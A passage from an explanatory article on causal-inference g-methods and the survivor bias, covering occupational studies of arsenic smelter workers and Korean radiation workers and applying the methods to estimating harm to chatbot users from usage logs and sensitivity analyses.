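Among undistressed users, a guess of 2 points leaves a risk of 8% for those who continued and 5% for those who stopped, so the guess is too low. A guess of 5 points leaves 5% for both groups. Among distressed users, a guess of 10 points makes the two groups' risks equal.

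The analyst then removes these effects from the heavy users' outcomes to find the effect of the first six months. Continuing caused 24 harms among undistressed users (5% of 480) and 8 among distressed users (10% of 80). Without those 32, the number of harmed users falls from 182 to 150, or 15%, compared with 10% of non-users. Early use therefore added 5 percentage points. If all 1,000 users had continued, continuing would have added an average of 7 points, giving the same total of 12.

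Naimi and colleagues test all three methods on an invented study of a million people with HIV, in which treatment at two points in time raises the number of immune cells by 50 per cubic millimeter. A comparison without adjustment gives an increase of 60.9. The first treatment affects the amount of virus in the blood, which affects who gets the second treatment, and adjusting for the amount of virus gives 42.6. Each of the g-methods gives 50.0.

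### When leavers can't be exposed

In most workplaces the positivity assumption fails. Naimi, Cole and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Comparison of Methods to Estimate the Hazard Ratio* that treating work status as a confounder may define a group in which nobody is exposed. Someone who has left a smelter has no chance of breathing its air at work, so the weight for an exposed former worker would be 1 ÷ 0. The same would happen in the chatbot example if every distressed user stopped, because no one would be left to represent the 400 distressed people under the plan of always using the chatbot.

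G-estimation can still estimate an effect when some groups contain only exposed or only unexposed people. It uses the groups that contain both, and assumes that the effect is the same in the rest. *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality*, a study of patients with kidney failure, cites this as an advantage over the other two g-methods.

The answer depends heavily on that assumption. If all the distressed users had stopped, g-estimation would apply the undistressed users' 5 points to everyone and give a total effect of 10 points. That is less than the true 12, because continuing is more dangerous for distressed people.

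### Arsenic at the Anaconda smelter

In his 1986 paper, Robins tried his method on data on copper smelter workers who had breathed arsenic, and found that the arsenic raised deaths from lung cancer and from all causes. Standard methods had not detected either effect. The workers were in Montana, according to Harvard University's *James Robins*.

Thirty years later, in *Reassessing the Link between Airborne Arsenic Exposure among Anaconda Copper Smelter Workers*, Keil and Richardson (2016) applied the g-formula to data on 8,014 men who had worked at a smelter in Anaconda, Montana, for at least a year between 1938 and 1956. By the end of 1990, 61% of them had died.

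Keil and Richardson built separate statistical models for three groups of causes of death, for leaving work, for returning to it and for exposure at work. They used the models to simulate the men's lives under different rules. When they left exposure unchanged, the simulated deaths closely matched the real ones, which is a useful check on the models. The table shows how many more men per 1,000 would die by age 70 under each rule than if there had been no arsenic at work.

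| Cause of death | Actual exposure (95% confidence interval) | Heavy exposure whenever at work |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 22 (10 to 35) | 89 |
| Heart disease | 7 (−1 to 15) | 25 |
| Cancers of the lungs and airways | 4 (−1 to 8) | 21 |
| Other causes | 11 (0 to 23) | 43 |

Earlier analyses of the same workforce, including one that adjusted for employment status, had linked arsenic to lung cancer but not to heart disease. Keil and Richardson show that this adjustment was unsuitable because exposure in the previous few years strongly predicted leaving the job. An extra year of breathing air with one milligram of arsenic per cubic meter multiplied a man's odds of leaving by about ten.

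The new result is stronger for deaths overall than for heart disease. The interval for heart disease just excludes zero by age 60 (4.8 extra deaths, 0.2 to 9.1) but includes it by age 70. Keil and Richardson caution that their results are only loosely comparable with earlier ones, because the earlier studies reported ratios of death rates and covered different ages. The g-formula may therefore not fully explain the different conclusion about heart disease.

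No statistical method could fill the gaps in the data. Almost every man had some exposure, so the estimates for a smelter without arsenic extrapolate beyond the data. There were no smoking records. A third of the men had started work before 1938, so the study missed colleagues who had left or died by then.

Keil and Richardson chose questions that did not require them to predict what would happen to a man exposed after leaving his job, because their rule of heavy exposure applied only while a man was employed.

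### Radiation in South Korean hospitals

Lee and colleagues used g-estimation in their 2024 study of medical workers who use diagnostic X-rays. They rejected weighting because it can be biased when exposure ends with employment. The table compares their results with those of a standard regression that adjusted for employment status and length of employment. The figures are hazard ratios comparing workers whose cumulative dose was above 1 millisievert with workers at or below it. The cumulative dose excludes the last ten years of exposure.

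| | Standard regression | G-estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, death from any cause | 1.26 (0.86 to 1.86) | 2.55 (1.97 to 3.23) |
| Men, new cancer | 1.34 (0.99 to 1.83) | 1.96 (1.52 to 2.55) |
| Women, death from any cause | 2.12 (0.97 to 4.62) | 0.72 (0.40 to 3.69) |
| Women, new cancer | 1.27 (0.88 to 1.82) | 0.83 (0.59 to 1.65) |
| Women, death from cancer | 1.18 (0.35 to 4.02) | 0.28 (0.12 to 0.73) |

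For deaths among men, the standard estimate is 51% lower than the one from g-estimation. Lee and colleagues think the survivor effect probably explains the gap, and they cite similar but smaller corrections elsewhere. G-estimation increased the estimated link between asbestos and lung cancer deaths by 35% in textile workers and between radon and lung cancer deaths by 39% in uranium miners.

The correction for men was smaller for new cancers than for deaths. The follow-up study by Lee and colleagues suggests this may be because leaving work was barely related to cancer, so there was little survivor effect to remove. Men who had left work were much more likely to die than those still working, but slightly less likely to develop cancer (hazard ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.08).

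The women's hazard ratio of 0.28 would mean that small doses of radiation prevented almost three-quarters of their cancer deaths, which is very hard to believe. G-estimation probably failed to remove some bias from the women's figures, or added some, so the doubling of deaths among men may not be reliable either. The researchers had no repeated measurements of the workers' health, so they had to use employment status as a substitute. They also had to assume that anyone employed in 2011 stayed employed afterwards.

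Lee and colleagues advise care in comparing the columns, because the two methods estimate slightly different quantities. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins thinks a finding deserves confidence only when several very different methods agree on it. Nobody has yet analyzed these workers with the g-formula, which could estimate what would happen if hospitals cut the dose for everyone still at work.

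### What usage logs can support

Park and colleagues explain that g-methods need repeated measurements of exposure, employment status and health. A usage log has excellent data on exposure. It may also contain signs of distress from the weeks before someone stops using the system, which most factory records lack. However, it has no record of what happens to people after they stop.

In the two-period example, 102 of the 182 harmed users had already stopped using the chatbot. Without their outcomes, a provider couldn't calculate the 15% risk for people who use the chatbot and then stop, and so couldn't tell whether continuing is harmful. It would also need outside data to estimate the 10% risk among people who never use it.

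The provider could still calculate the 22% risk of always using the chatbot, because the weights of 1.25 and 5 depend only on who was distressed in the first period and who continued, and the log contains both. This method, called weighting for departure, uses the people who remain to represent similar people who left. Robins and Rotnitzky introduced it in 1992, after doctors had noticed that patients who stopped coming to a clinic differed from other patients in important ways.

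The result needs to be labeled as the risk if nobody had left, because it differs from the share of these 1,000 users who actually came to harm, which is 18%. The harms also have to appear in the log, which rules out hospital admissions that users never mention.

Weighting for departure helps only if recorded facts explain who leaves. Suppose a classifier detects distress in only half of the 400 distressed users. The provider would see 200 distressed users, of whom 20% continued, and 800 apparently undistressed users, of whom 65% continued. The weights would be 5 and 1.54, and the estimated risk would be 17.8%, which closes less than half of the gap between the unweighted 14.3% and the true 22%. If the provider had no usable sign of distress, weighting would change nothing. A similar lack of information is probably why weighting failed in the Michigan autoworker study.

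A provider needs to record only the reasons for leaving that are connected with harm. People who leave because they lose interest or object to a government contract don't bias the estimate if they are otherwise like the people who stay.

Researchers studying factory workers have an easier task than AI providers if they can trace deaths after workers leave. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe an example that Robins gave in 1987, about rubber workers exposed to formaldehyde. Lung cancer made some of them leave and later killed them, but nobody had recorded who had cancer before leaving. The g-formula could still estimate the effect of the exposure on survival, because illness affected later exposure only by making people leave, and the records included both departures and deaths. When people stop using an AI system, their exposure ends and so does their record in the usage log, so the provider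 has to know why they left.

Even when researchers follow people who leave, some of those people will be using a rival service. Suppose that, in the example, half of the distressed people who stop and half of the others who stop switch to an equally harmful chatbot. The risk after "stopping" would then appear to be 18.5% instead of 15%, and the apparent effect of continuing would fall from 7 percentage points to 3.5. The provider's product would seem safer because its former users were still being harmed elsewhere.

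This is also a problem for the consistency assumption. The kidney study warns that patients could change their score on its measure of health through diet, exercise or treatment for inflammation, each of which might affect survival differently. Likewise, "stopping" could mean quitting AI altogether, moving to another chatbot or losing an account. An estimate of the effect of stopping means little unless researchers record which of these happened to each person.

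A study that enrolls people at first use and follows those who leave could meet these needs. Its researchers would survey everyone, perhaps monthly, about their distress, their use of any chatbot and any harm. They could then ask questions like those in the Anaconda study, such as how many people would come to harm if every active user received a less flattering version of the model. Because the change would apply only to active users, the researchers would not have to predict how the chatbot would affect people who had stopped using it.

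G-methods can't be used with incident databases. The calculation uses everyone in the table of heavy users, including the 818 who came to no harm. An incident database would contain at most the other 182, and probably only a few of them. Those records aren't enough to calculate the share of users who became distressed, the share who continued or the risk in any group. Adding an estimate of total users from another source wouldn't help, because g-methods require a record of what each person did and in what order.

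### Sensitivity analysis for unexplained departure

A provider that can't follow people after they leave can still use a sensitivity analysis to show how much its estimate depends on what happened to them. The analyst repeats the calculation with different assumed values for something the data don't show.

For the 1,000 heavy users, the log would show 80 harms among the 560 who continued. The unknown quantity is k, the risk for people who left divided by the risk for people who stayed and had the same recorded distress. If k were 1, the 120 undistressed leavers would have a risk of 10% and the 320 distressed leavers a risk of 40%, so 140 of them would come to harm. In general:

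**harmed share = (80 + 140 × k) ÷ 1,000**

| Leavers' risk relative to similar stayers (k) | Harmed leavers | Harmed share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35 | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 15% |
| 1 | 140 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 210 | 29% |

The true share of 18.2% corresponds to a k of about 0.73. It is below 1 because, in this example, leaving protected people from harm. In reality, k could be well above 1 if people left because of a crisis that the log didn't record. The table is more informative than worst-case bounds, which run from 8% if no leavers were harmed to 52% if all of them were.

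Some conclusions hold for almost any plausible k. Suppose a survey finds that 10% of similar non-users come to harm. The heavy users' figure would fall below 10% only if k were less than about 0.14, meaning that leavers had less than about a seventh of the risk of similar people who stayed. The provider could then be fairly confident that its heavy users fare worse than non-users, without knowing by how much. To conclude that the chatbot caused the difference, it would still need to know that the two groups were alike at the start.

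Choosing a range for k takes outside evidence. Danish men who left electrical work died at about three times the rate of those who stayed, but that comparison didn't match the men on prior health, and death is a different kind of harm. No comparable figure exists for chatbot users. Providers could publish the whole table and let readers judge for themselves.

The best way to narrow the range is to contact some of the people who left. If 200 randomly chosen leavers in this example all replied, the estimate would usually be within about 3 points of the true 18%. If only some replied, the analyst would need a new k for those who didn't, but it would apply to fewer people and so have less effect on the result.
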